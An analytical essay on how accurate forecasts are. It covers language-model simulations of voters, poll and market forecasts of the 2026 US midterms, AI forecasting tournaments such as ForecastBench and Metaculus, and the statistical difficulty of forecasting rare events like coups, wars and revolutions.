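Aaru's defense was less convincing. Its cofounder Cameron Fink told Semafor that the predictions were within the margin of error. A margin of error describes how far a poll may stray because its respondents are a random sample. Simulated voters aren't a random sample, so the term doesn't apply to them. Fink also said that the method is more accurate than polling, but no dated record supports this, and Aaru has taken down its 2024 forecast page. A later report by Aaru and the consultancy EY describes two cases in which a simulated estimate was closer to the truth than a survey, but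 neither estimate was a prediction made in advance. Ben Warner, cofounder of the rival company Electric Twin, thinks that asking people how they will vote probably beats using other data, but sees a role for simulation in modeling turnout.

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, correctly forecast that Trump would win the 2024 US presidential election. They had their results by October 30, before Election Day. They had GPT-4o answer as 6,571 respondents from a 2020 election survey, then added up the simulated votes state by state. All three versions of their method gave Trump about 300 of the 538 electoral votes, and he won 312.

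The simulated voters behind this forecast were often unrealistic. In the version that told the model to consider each state's political history, none of them voted for Harris in Alaska, Idaho, Montana or Nebraska, and all of them did in Hawaii. Polls had her at 43% in Alaska. This version also put Harris ahead in Georgia, Michigan and Nevada, all of which Trump won. Another version averaged the simulated votes with past results, which had 80% of the weight in the published state figures, so a 10-point error in the simulated votes would move the forecast by only 2 points.

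A simulation that gets at least three states wrong is not a clear improvement on copying the results of an earlier election. Trump won the same states in 2024 as in 2016, plus Nevada, so a forecaster who copied the 2016 map would have missed one state. Copying the 2020 map would have missed six, though, and nobody could be sure in advance which map to copy.

Asking models directly about national opinion also went badly in 2024. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used predictions that researchers had collected from several models almost daily during the campaign, about what percentage of voters would view each candidate favorably. All nine models that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favorability. Their median was about 60%, 10–15 points above the average of five polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put her well above 80%. The errors for Trump were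 smaller and went in both directions, and internet access did not consistently improve the predictions. Pew's digital twins later overstated Trump's approval, so a forecaster can't correct for such errors by assuming that models always favor the same party.

### Recall of past elections

Many simulations look better than these because the model's training data included the result. Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate voting in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The version with political history got only two states wrong for 2016 and one for 2020, but GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and would have included both results. The researchers also chose the weight on past results by checking which value reproduced known winners.

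A Czech study measured how much a model can simply remember. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, simulated the 2021 parliamentary election with four OpenAI models and the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. Each model gave every respondent a probability of voting and a probability for each party. A respondent's contribution to a party was the product of the two:

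weight = P(party, if voting) × P(voting)

Each party's predicted share was its total weight divided by the total for all parties. The best models missed the official shares by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, which is within the range of errors in late Czech polls. GPT-4.1 was more accurate when the researchers asked it for the national result directly, without simulating voters from the respondents' profiles, and missed by only 0.5 points.

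Neruda and colleagues study what models have learned about who votes for whom, and don't present this as a forecast. The results on vote choice are fairly good, as the simulations grouped the parties into the two blocs that Czech voters and experts would recognize. The simulations were less reliable on turnout. The smallest model gave 61% of respondents no chance of voting, although about 65% of Czechs voted.

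A forecaster in 2021 would also have had to anticipate strategic voting. In the last phase of the campaign, about 370,000 voters moved from the alliance of the Pirates and Mayors to the center-right coalition Spolu, which looked like the stronger challenger to the governing party. In the simulation by GPT-4o, the two alliances drew on similar people, with a correlation of 0.76 between their predicted shares. This suggests that voters could move between the alliances, but not whether or in which direction they would. GPT-4o was trained two years later, so its training data could have included the outcome.

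### Polls and models in the 2026 midterms

The US midterms of November 2026 are a better test, because no model's training data included the result. Most published forecasts were based on polls and did not simulate individuals.

Rational Ground's *We Built Our Own Election Forecast* (2026) describes one such model. The newsletter adjusted 866 polls of individual races for each pollster's usual lean and combined them with 473 polls asking which party people would support for Congress. It added each place's voting history, a bonus for incumbents, and campaign money. The model then simulated the election 20,000 times, and a party's chance of winning was the share of simulations it won. The October 8 forecast gave Democrats a 65% chance of taking the Senate and a 91% chance of taking the House.

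Democrats' chances had risen by election day. Hindustan Times (2026), citing a Yahoo Finance analysis, reports that poll-based models gave them a 96.2% chance of winning the House and an 80.2% chance of winning the Senate, while prediction markets gave them 94% and 77.3%. Democrats won both chambers. Morris (2026), who also worked on Verasight's tests of simulated samples, published a model that gave similar chances and forecast the number of seats. The table compares these forecasts, a poll that Morris ran with Verasight, and the polling average cited in *The Aftermath of the Blue Tsunami of 2026* (2026), from the conservative site RedState. The results are from early counts.

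| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic lead in the House vote, polling average | 8.8 points | 13–14 points |
| Democratic lead in the House vote, Morris and Verasight poll | 12 points | 13–14 points |
| Democratic House seats, Morris | about 240 | at least 250 |
| Democratic Senate seats, Morris | 53 | at least 55 |

The forecasts were therefore right about who would control Congress but too low on the size of the victory. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) compared final polling averages with results in 12 contested Senate races. The averages also understated the Democrat's margin in all 12, by 4.75 points on average. Pew Research Center found the same shared polling error in its larger set of races.

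The averages still had the right candidate ahead in 11 of the 12 races, missing only South Carolina. This was partly luck, because most of the errors added to a lead that the Democrat already had. If the averages had been off by 4.75 points in the other direction in every race, they would have had the wrong candidate ahead in Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Texas. Counting correct winners therefore makes the 2026 polls look more accurate than they were.

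Choosing the best pollster in advance would have been difficult. According to RedState, the polling firm AtlasIntel was almost exactly right in showing Democrats winning the national vote by 14 points, but it had failed completely in the New Jersey governor's race a year earlier. Campbell (2026), in *While Democrats are celebrating, pollsters are breathing sighs of relief*, notes that polls in the Texas governor's race had the Republican ahead by a few points, but the Democrat won by double digits. Campbell, who has written a history of polling failures, still considers the polls' overall performance perhaps the most reassuring since 2008, because they showed the general direction.

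Morris reports that a forecast based only on President Trump's approval rating would have worked well months ahead for both chambers of Congress. This fits Gelman and King's finding, although they studied presidential elections. Morris was also judging his own tool after a success.

### Turnout

It isn't yet clear how much of the Democratic victory came from turnout. RedState reports that Democrats got 98% as many votes as in 2024 and Republicans only 68%, and concludes that Republicans lost mainly because their voters stayed home. But we can't tell from these totals how many Republicans stayed home and how many switched, because a voter who switches also lowers the Republican total while adding to the Democratic one.

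Other figures in the same article suggest a smaller role for turnout. The analyst Sean Trende found that Democrats and people leaning toward them made up 48% of the electorate and Republicans and their leaners 44%, which he did not consider a mass collapse in Republican participation. The two parties had been nearly level in 2024. If 98% of one side and 68% of the other had returned and nobody had switched, the split would have been about 59 to 41. This comparison is rough because party identification differs from past vote. But Republicans lost independents by 17 points after Trump had lost them by 3, which suggests that some voters switched. Official records of who voted should eventually allow a better estimate.

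A forecaster had to make an assumption about turnout before the election, and that assumption affected the size of the Democrats' lead. In Morris's poll, they led by 12 points among likely voters and by 14 among people who said they would definitely vote.

### Markets and human forecasters

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scores forecasts for 16 races as they stood on the day before the election. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it was grading its own product, but it publishes many of the probabilities. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, and the market had 0.101. These figures assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

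The lead is small and based on few races. Iowa alone accounts for about two fifths of it, because superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. South Carolina accounts for about a third of each total score, because the Democrat won there even though superforecasters had given her a 30% chance and the market 26%. Polls also understated Democrats nearly everywhere that year, so anyone who gave every Democrat a slightly higher chance than the market did would have beaten it.

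Accuracy claims deserve little weight without a list of the forecasts behind them. *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who put Polymarket's accuracy at about 98%. Most congressional races are safe for one party, so someone who included them all could get a similar figure without any skill. Markets did much worse on Brazil's presidential election, giving the eventual winner only a 20% chance.

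### Language models on the midterms

Rational Ground also asked Claude and ChatGPT to predict the midterms. It had them write scenes from an election-night broadcast in which an anchor announces the winner, rather than give a probability, and counted how often each candidate won. The idea came from a 2024 study in which ChatGPT made better predictions when telling a story set in the future. That approach had worked best when the answer was already in the training data, so the midterms were a stricter test.

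The models wrote each scene in two versions, a blind one based only on the race, the candidates and the date, and a briefed one that also drew on Rational Ground's polling average, the latest polls and fundraising figures. Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here’s What They Said* published early results before the vote. In the blind scenes, both models mostly had Republicans winning the Senate races in Texas, Ohio and Kansas, as those states' history would suggest, but Democrats won all three. In all 24 usable briefed scenes about Texas, the winner was the Democrat James Talarico, who also won the actual election.

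The briefing also changed the overall forecast. Giving the blind scenes a weight of 20% in Rational Ground's model lowered the Democrats' chance of taking the Senate from 66% to 59%, while the briefed scenes raised it to 71%. The briefed models did better on these races, but it isn't clear that they added anything to the polls in the briefing.

They were also far too certain. Rational Ground's model gave Talarico a 65% chance. If that was correct, the expected Brier score is about 0.23 for a 65% forecast and 0.35 for a 100% forecast. The 24 identical scenes scored a perfect 0 because Talarico won, but they would have scored 1 if he had lost. Refusals also complicate the test, since Claude declined to write roughly 45% of the blind scenes and 17% of the briefed ones, while ChatGPT never declined.

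A single late-October forecast by Grok gives a little more evidence. Attkisson (2026), in *AI*, asked it to consider polls, trends and turnout. Grok correctly predicted Democratic wins in Texas, Ohio, Maine and Michigan but wrongly predicted Republican wins in Iowa and Kansas. The eventual winner led the final polling averages in all six states. Grok's stated reason for its Kansas prediction was that the state's Republican history outweighed the surprisingly close polls, so departing from the polls made its forecast less accurate. It also predicted a Democratic gain of 15–20 House seats, but the actual gain was at least 35.

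These tests were informal, and the models may have lacked the search tools and careful procedures of the best AI forecasting systems. The evidence on those systems comes from tournaments.

### Parity on ForecastBench

By July 2026, AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions concern data series such as stock prices and interest rates. The rest come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and often concern one-off events. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models, and has another model combine them.

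Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. On the full set of questions, a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, compared with 0.14–0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. It doesn't show that the accuracy is equal, since a noisy comparison can hide a real difference. The institute's title accordingly says only that the models have "likely" reached parity.

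Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the human baseline. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone, whereas AI developers can keep submitting better systems. In earlier trials, teams that discussed and updated their predictions did better than individuals. Because the humans and the newer AI systems answered different questions, the institute also has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026. Until those results are available, ForecastBench supports the claim that AI systems match individual superforecasters' 2024 performance, but not that they match a team of superforecasters working today.

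Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their predictions are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged. The table uses the Brier Index, on which higher is better.

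| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Most AI entries would have done better by copying the price they had seen. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. But Dominus argues it is fair to test Cassi and the superforecasters on their own, because others had singled them out before the analysis. Tested this way, both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

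The copying objection is therefore strong against most systems but not against the best one. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters of the same event should usually agree. Still, both the best AI and the best humans started from the judgment of other people who had money or reputation at stake. A party that wants a forecast for an obscure district may have no market to start from. The score of 51.5 without a price probably understates what AI could do there, because the baseline models had no search tools.

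### Metaculus contests

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. The questions included whether a US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centers, and what Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

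The cup lasts only four months, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results, even though its author works with Preseen, a company whose AI had finished third in the spring cup. The newspaper also reports that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is weak evidence about AI forecasting in general, because the news doesn't cover traders who lose $35.

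Metaculus runs a stricter comparison with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. Combining all 274 bots gave a much worse result than combining the best ten, so a user has to know which bots forecast well.

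Together, the contests make it very likely that the best AI systems are close to top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about forecasts over several years, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

### Leaders' incentives and promises

Tournament rankings don't show what forecasters get wrong. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, studied this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. They used 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025, mostly in politics, policy and economics. AI agents could search about 15 million web pages that the company had saved before the events happened. The researchers used only models whose training data ended before October 2025, and they excluded a newer one that showed signs of having the outcomes in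 its training data.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a Brier score of 0.131, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.143), GPT-5.4 (0.151) and Grok 4.20 (0.165). A more elaborate system built by FutureSearch got 0.119 on a slightly smaller set. To judge these numbers, it helps to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − refinement + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Opus scored 0.131, with refinement of 0.073 and calibration error of 0.005, so uncertainty was 0.131 + 0.073 − 0.005, or about 0.20. Its error was therefore about a third lower than that of a forecaster who knew only the overall frequency. Grok had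 the smallest calibration error of the four but the worst score, because its refinement was only 0.039.

Expert human forecasters then reviewed Opus's reasoning on 130 questions where it had done badly or much worse than FutureSearch's own system. They considered most of the forecasts good despite the result, but found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Some were mistakes in handling probabilities, such as relying on a base rate after the process behind it had changed. The others mostly came from misjudging what political and business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they said.

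One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president, Chris Piwuna, said the next phase would be total, with no going back. Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike. The union instead suspended the warning strike on October 22, gave the government a month, and signed an agreement in December that included a 40% pay rise.

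At the same press conference, Piwuna had said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. Opus's research notes included this, but its final reasoning did not. FutureSearch's system gave only a 30% chance. It took into account progress on five of the union's seven demands, the union's habit of giving governments time after a warning strike, and the Christmas closure of universities. Opus had treated a bargaining threat as a plan. A strong threat is not always good evidence that a strike is coming, because if the threat works, the government makes an offer and the union doesn't have to strike.

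Opus also underestimated the chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and waste bill. It gave 30%, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled the bill without voting on it. Its reasoning left out that Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit and would want an achievement to present there. FutureSearch's system gave 70%, and the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

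These cases show a weakness, but they don't show how common it is, because the reviewers looked only at forecasts that had gone wrong and the questions leaned toward politics, where such mistakes are easiest to make. FutureSearch's system avoided both errors using the same saved pages, which suggests that better procedures can reduce the problem. The system was much more likely than Opus to emphasize how its own forecast might be wrong.

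### Forecasting without simulated individuals

Forecasting a collective outcome doesn't require an accurate simulation of the individuals behind it. FutureSearch's system didn't simulate Nigeria's lecturers or Brazil's legislators one by one, and the poll-based models of the midterms contained no simulated voters. A poll taken in late October already reflects what millions of people have heard, discussed and decided, so the forecaster only has to estimate how far off it is and what might still change. Similarly, a union's past behavior reflects many decisions that nobody could reconstruct individually. Jiang and colleagues' forecast picked the right winner even though its simulated voters were plainly unrealistic.

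It does require fresh information about real people. Without the polls, Claude and ChatGPT relied on the history of Texas and Kansas. Nate Silver, who edits Silver Bulletin, points out that a model can estimate the views of a hard-to-reach group from past patterns, but it can't detect a change in those views unless someone asks the group's members.

Good scores on these questions don't show that a forecaster can predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose two forecasters both gave a 30% chance of the Nigerian strike. The first thought the government had an 80% chance of making a generous pay offer, and that the chance of a strike was 20% with the offer and 70% without it. That gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. The second thought the chance was 30% whatever the government did. Both get a Brier score of 0.09, because there was no strike. They would give different advice to a minister deciding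 whether to make the offer, and the minister couldn't use their scores to choose between them.

Tournaments could include direct questions about such choices, but few have. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

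## Historical data on revolutions, coups and other rare events

Forecasting tournaments can be used to separate good forecasters from bad ones because they include hundreds of questions about events that happen fairly often. Coups, revolutions and outbreaks of civil war are much rarer, and nearly every country has none in a typical year. So even a very good warning system gives mostly false alarms, and it can take decades to find out whether one system is better than another.

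### False alarms

Suppose that coups happen in 1% of country-years (one country observed for one year), and that a warning system is right 90% of the time, both when a coup is coming and when none is. In 10,000 country-years there will be 100 coups, and the system will warn of 90 of them. But it will also give warnings in 990 of the 9,900 country-years without a coup, so only 90 of its 1,080 warnings, or about 8%, will be correct.

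The risk of a coup is about 8% after a warning and 0.1% without one, so a country with a warning is more than 70 times as likely to have a coup. The warnings are therefore informative, even though the system is less accurate overall than always predicting no coup, which is right 99% of the time.

### How long it takes to score a forecast

Now suppose that every country's true risk is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1% and another says 2%. In a country-year without a coup, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the first forecaster is ahead by 0.0003. If there is a coup, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9604, and the second forecaster is ahead by 0.0197. The first forecaster's average lead is

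0.99 × 0.0003 − 0.01 × 0.0197 = 0.0001

The lead in a single country-year has a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is 20 times the expected lead. Over *n* independent country-years, the standard error of the average lead is 0.002/√*n*. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors, √*n* has to be 40, so *n* has to be 1,600, which is ten years of data for 160 countries.

After one year, the forecaster who is wrong has about a one in five chance of being ahead, because three coups anywhere in the world are enough. By the same calculation, it would take ten years of data to show that a correct forecast of 1% is better than always forecasting 0%. Large errors show up much sooner, and a forecaster who gave every country a 20% risk would almost certainly do badly within a year. But the difference between 1% and 2% could matter a lot to an insurer or an aid agency.

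The real requirement is larger because crises in different countries are linked. The East European governments fell within months of one another in 1989, and the Arab uprisings spread across borders in 2011. A forecaster who underestimated the risk in one of these countries probably underestimated it in the others too, so the errors are not independent. The formula for the shared errors of simulated voters also applies here. If the results for any two countries in the same year have a correlation of 0.02, a year of data on 160 countries is worth only about as much as data on 38 independent countries. The requirement then rises from ten years of data to 42, and the causes of coups may change in that time.

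Wars are linked too. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counted 65 conflicts involving a government in 2025, in only 35 countries, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Conflicts Between States Highest Level Since World War II*. Eight were between states, twice as many as the year before, but several of these belonged to one regional conflict involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. Scoring them as separate events would overstate how much evidence the year provides about any forecaster's accuracy.

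### A century of presidential elections

US presidential elections are rare events for the purpose of scoring forecasts, because they produce only one result every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long a skilled forecaster needs to build a better record than a pundit who tosses a coin. To have a 95% chance of being ahead, a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight had done over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

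It takes even longer to tell two good forecasters apart. If the favorite's true chance of winning is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of one who says 85%.

State results help less than one might expect because errors in different states are correlated and a few closely divided states decide the winner. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections and compared a forecaster who knew the true probabilities with four real forecasts. Distinguishing that forecaster from the real forecasts took 56 to 88 years using state-by-state Brier scores, and from 156 to more than 4,000 years using errors in the predicted electoral vote.

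These numbers depend on a strict standard of proof, and someone who has to choose a forecaster today could reasonably accept weaker evidence. Forecasts of vote shares also give more information per election than forecasts of who will win, because we can measure how far off they were. But they don't yet show which kind of forecast is more accurate either. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the two-party vote by an average of 0.9 points, and forecasts based on conditions such as economic growth missed by 1.0.

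The main reason to trust the AI systems that do well on ForecastBench to predict coups is their good record on other questions, but that skill may not carry over. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that forecasting skill carries over from sports, or even congressional races, to presidential elections. Whether it carries over from ordinary political questions to coups is harder to check, because there are so few coups to test it on.

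### The Political Instability Task Force

The best-known statistical model of rare political crises comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the CIA funded. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, looked for conditions that precede instability by two years. They counted civil wars, genocides, and sudden collapses of democracy or of central government. Between 1955 and 2003 they found 141 such episodes, which began in only 1.9% of country-years. (They dated the start of Iran's to October 1977, a month after the CIA study that had judged the Shah's position very secure.)

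With so few cases, they used a method that medical researchers use for rare diseases. They took the 117 onsets with usable data and matched each with three countries from the same region and year that had stayed stable. Then they searched for the variables that best separated the two groups. Four were enough:

- the type of government
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighboring countries had major armed conflicts
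- whether the state discriminated severely against a minority

The type of government mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy in which rival blocs treated politics as winner-take-all, such as Thailand before the 2006 coup. The odds of instability under such governments were more than 30 times those under full autocracies, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 14 to 101).

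The model classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases correctly. This does not mean that 80% of its warnings would come true, because one case in four in the matched sample was an onset, about 13 times the real frequency. The sample also left out many countries that were hard to classify, because stable countries had to have been calm for at least seven years, from two years before the data to four years after.

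Goldstone and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test on all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model using only earlier data and treated a score in the top fifth as a warning. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that were onsets | 25% | 1.7% |
| Onsets that the model flagged | 80% | 86% |
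| Stable cases that it did not flag | 82% | 81% |
| Warnings that came true | 59% | 7% |

The model classified cases about equally well in both tests, but the share of its warnings that came true fell from 59% in the matched sample to 7% in the realistic test, because onsets were much rarer there. In the realistic test, it flagged 18 of the 21 onsets and gave 233 false alarms. Among the highest-risk tenth of countries, the share of cases that were onsets fell from 87% in the matched sample to about 11% (14 of roughly 125) in the realistic test.

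Even the realistic test slightly favored the model, because the researchers had chosen the four variables using data that included most of the test period. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the years of the test, and was relatively poor afterward. The Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies to which the model had assigned a fairly low risk, were only part of the reason. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. By the time forecasters have the decades of data needed to validate a model, the conditions under which it worked may therefore have changed.

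### Continuing wars and new ones

PRIO and Uppsala University developed the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of battle deaths up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), it correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024.

That record is hard to judge without a comparison. Wars often last for years, so someone who copied the previous year's list of the deadliest countries would also get many of them right. The forecast for 2026, which PRIO published near the end of 2025, ranked Ukraine, Palestine/Israel and Sudan highest, and all three were already at war. Iran was not among the ten countries listed, but Israel and the United States attacked it in late February 2026. One miss doesn't prove much, particularly since the list gave only average predicted deaths and the model may have assigned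 some risk to a war there. Still, people most want warnings about this type of event.

VIEWS also organizes competitions that do compare conflict models with simple forecasts. In an earlier round, entrants predicted changes in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that a forecast of no change beat most of the models, and that even very sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

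In the next round, 13 teams forecast the probability of every possible death toll instead of a single number. This is a sensible change because a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of 2 deaths both average 1.2, but only the first is a warning of a possible massacre. A benchmark called conflictology takes the death tolls of the last 12 months in the same country and treats each as equally likely for the coming months. For small areas within countries, it also uses death tolls from neighboring areas. In February 2025, partway through the forecast year, PRIO ranked conflictology first for both countries and small areas, ahead of all the teams' models.

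Conflictology can't predict a new war. If a country has had 12 months without deaths, conflictology assigns a 100% chance to another month without any. It can still win because there are no deaths in 87% of country-months, and because the competition's main score, a generalization of the Brier score, hardly penalizes it for ignoring small risks. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of an outbreak that kills 120 people. A model that assigns the outbreak exactly that probability will get an average score only 1% better than one that assigns it zero. A team could therefore have made progress on predicting new wars without overtaking conflictology. Organizers could score peaceful countries separately, but they would again have to wait for enough outbreaks.

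Forecasts within countries have similar difficulties. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) presents a VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 that looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. The paper reports that VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 of the map's squares, while only 7 had that many. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted 8 such squares. ShapeFinder's developers chose this example, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

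### Language models and the outbreak of war

Language models could help predict new outbreaks, because they can read reports of unpaid soldiers or a split in the cabinet that a yearly dataset would miss. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. No one seems to have published a test that scores their forecasts of coups or new wars for every country over a year or more.

The closest study is Li, Li and Zhou's *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which tested AI models on the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The researchers picked 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, gave the models only news from before each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models often reasoned well about deterrence and military costs, and some predicted escalation before the fighting started. They were more reliable on economic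 and logistical matters than on politics with many actors. Over time, their forecasts tended to shift from quick containment to a longer war.

This tells us little about how well the models would warn of a war. The researchers chose this crisis because it had become a war, so a model that predicted war in every crisis would have looked impressive. A fair test would include crises that did not lead to war. The 42 questions also concern a single conflict. If the results for any two questions had a correlation of 0.2, all 42 would provide less information than five independent questions. Li and colleagues say they did not intend the study as a forecasting benchmark.

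Testing models on older coups would supply more cases, but the models' training data includes accounts of those coups. Li and colleagues cite research showing that instructing a model to ignore an outcome in its training data does not reliably stop that outcome from affecting its reasoning. So researchers have to record forecasts now and wait for the outcomes.

Language models may be more useful as a supplement to existing forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 4,974 general questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Without a search tool, the best model had a Brier score about 25% worse than these forecasts, but combining the models with the existing forecasts improved the score by 3.35%.

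A less accurate forecaster can still help improve a better forecast. Suppose a statistical model gives every country a 2% risk of a coup, when the true risk is 1% in half of them and 3% in the rest. A language model estimates 5% for the lower-risk half and 15% for the higher-risk half, which is far too high but puts the countries in the right order. Moving the statistical forecast 6% of the way toward the language model's gives about 2.2% and 2.8%. This reduces the avoidable part of the Brier score, which comes from inaccurate risk estimates, by more than a quarter.

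Tiwari and colleagues found that the models made larger corrections where fewer people had traded or forecast. That is mildly encouraging for countries that few forecasters follow, although hardly any of the questions were about rare political crises. The improvement was about twice as large when the models had not seen the existing forecast before making their own.

### Ranking countries by risk

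Defenders of these models reasonably reply that many decisions don't require knowing when a crisis will happen. A foreign ministry that could send mediators to only a fifth of countries could have covered 18 of the 21 onsets from 1995 to 2004 by using the Task Force ranking, compared with about four by choosing countries at random.

The Task Force results suggest that the model mostly measures lasting vulnerability. It was only slightly more accurate with data from one year before an onset than from two, and it still classified about 75% of cases correctly with data from four years before. A model that detected immediate causes should lose much more accuracy with older data. These results also fit models of thresholds and concealed preferences, in which a country can stay close to a tipping point for years before a minor event sets off a revolution.

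The chance of an onset accumulates when a country stays vulnerable for years. At a constant risk of 11% a year, a country has a 44% chance of at least one onset within five years and a 69% chance within ten. Goldstone and colleagues estimated these chances directly for countries entering the highest-risk tenth, and got almost half within five years and nearly 70% within ten. A yearly risk of 7% or 11% is high enough to justify planning for refugees or keeping up contacts with the opposition.

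Whether a warning is worth acting on depends on the cost of a false alarm. The Task Force model gave about 14 warnings for each one that came true, so a response that always works is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 14 times its cost. If it works only one time in four, the harm has to be more than 56 times the cost. Training local mediators could easily pass this test, but evacuating an embassy for a year could not. An evacuation also requires a forecast of timing, which the ranking doesn't provide.

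The figure of 18 out of 21 is probably too optimistic for today, given the decline in performance that Bowlsby and colleagues found. The ranking also doesn't show how to lower a country's risk. Infant mortality may predict instability because it reflects generally poor government, in which case a vaccination campaign could save many children without making a coup less likely. Goldstone and colleagues find it hopeful that political institutions matter more than mountains or population size, which governments can't quickly change. But they warn that reform can be destabilizing, since an autocracy on its way to full democracy may first become a partial democracy with factions, the most dangerous type in their model.

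### The 3.5% rule

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. None of them failed after at least 3.5% of the population took part in a peak event, such as a mass demonstration. This finding became known as the 3.5% rule, and activists have used it as a guide to action.

In a 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth lists two exceptions to the rule, campaigns that failed despite passing the threshold. An armed revolt in Brunei in 1962 involved about 4% of the population, and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 involved more than 6%. Both countries were small monarchies that got military help from abroad, Brunei from Britain and Bahrain from a Saudi-led force. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so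 falling short of it is not a sign that a movement will fail.

Even a perfect record would not have proved much, because few campaigns get that large. If 15 campaigns had passed the threshold and all had won, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate 15 wins in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Crowd sizes are also usually rough estimates.

It's also unclear how far large crowds cause victory. Many people wait to join until a government looks weak, so a crowd may pass 3.5% of the population because the government is already falling. The rule would then be a fairly good conditional forecast, though a late one. It would be much less reliable as a causal forecast of what happens if organizers bring that many people onto the streets.

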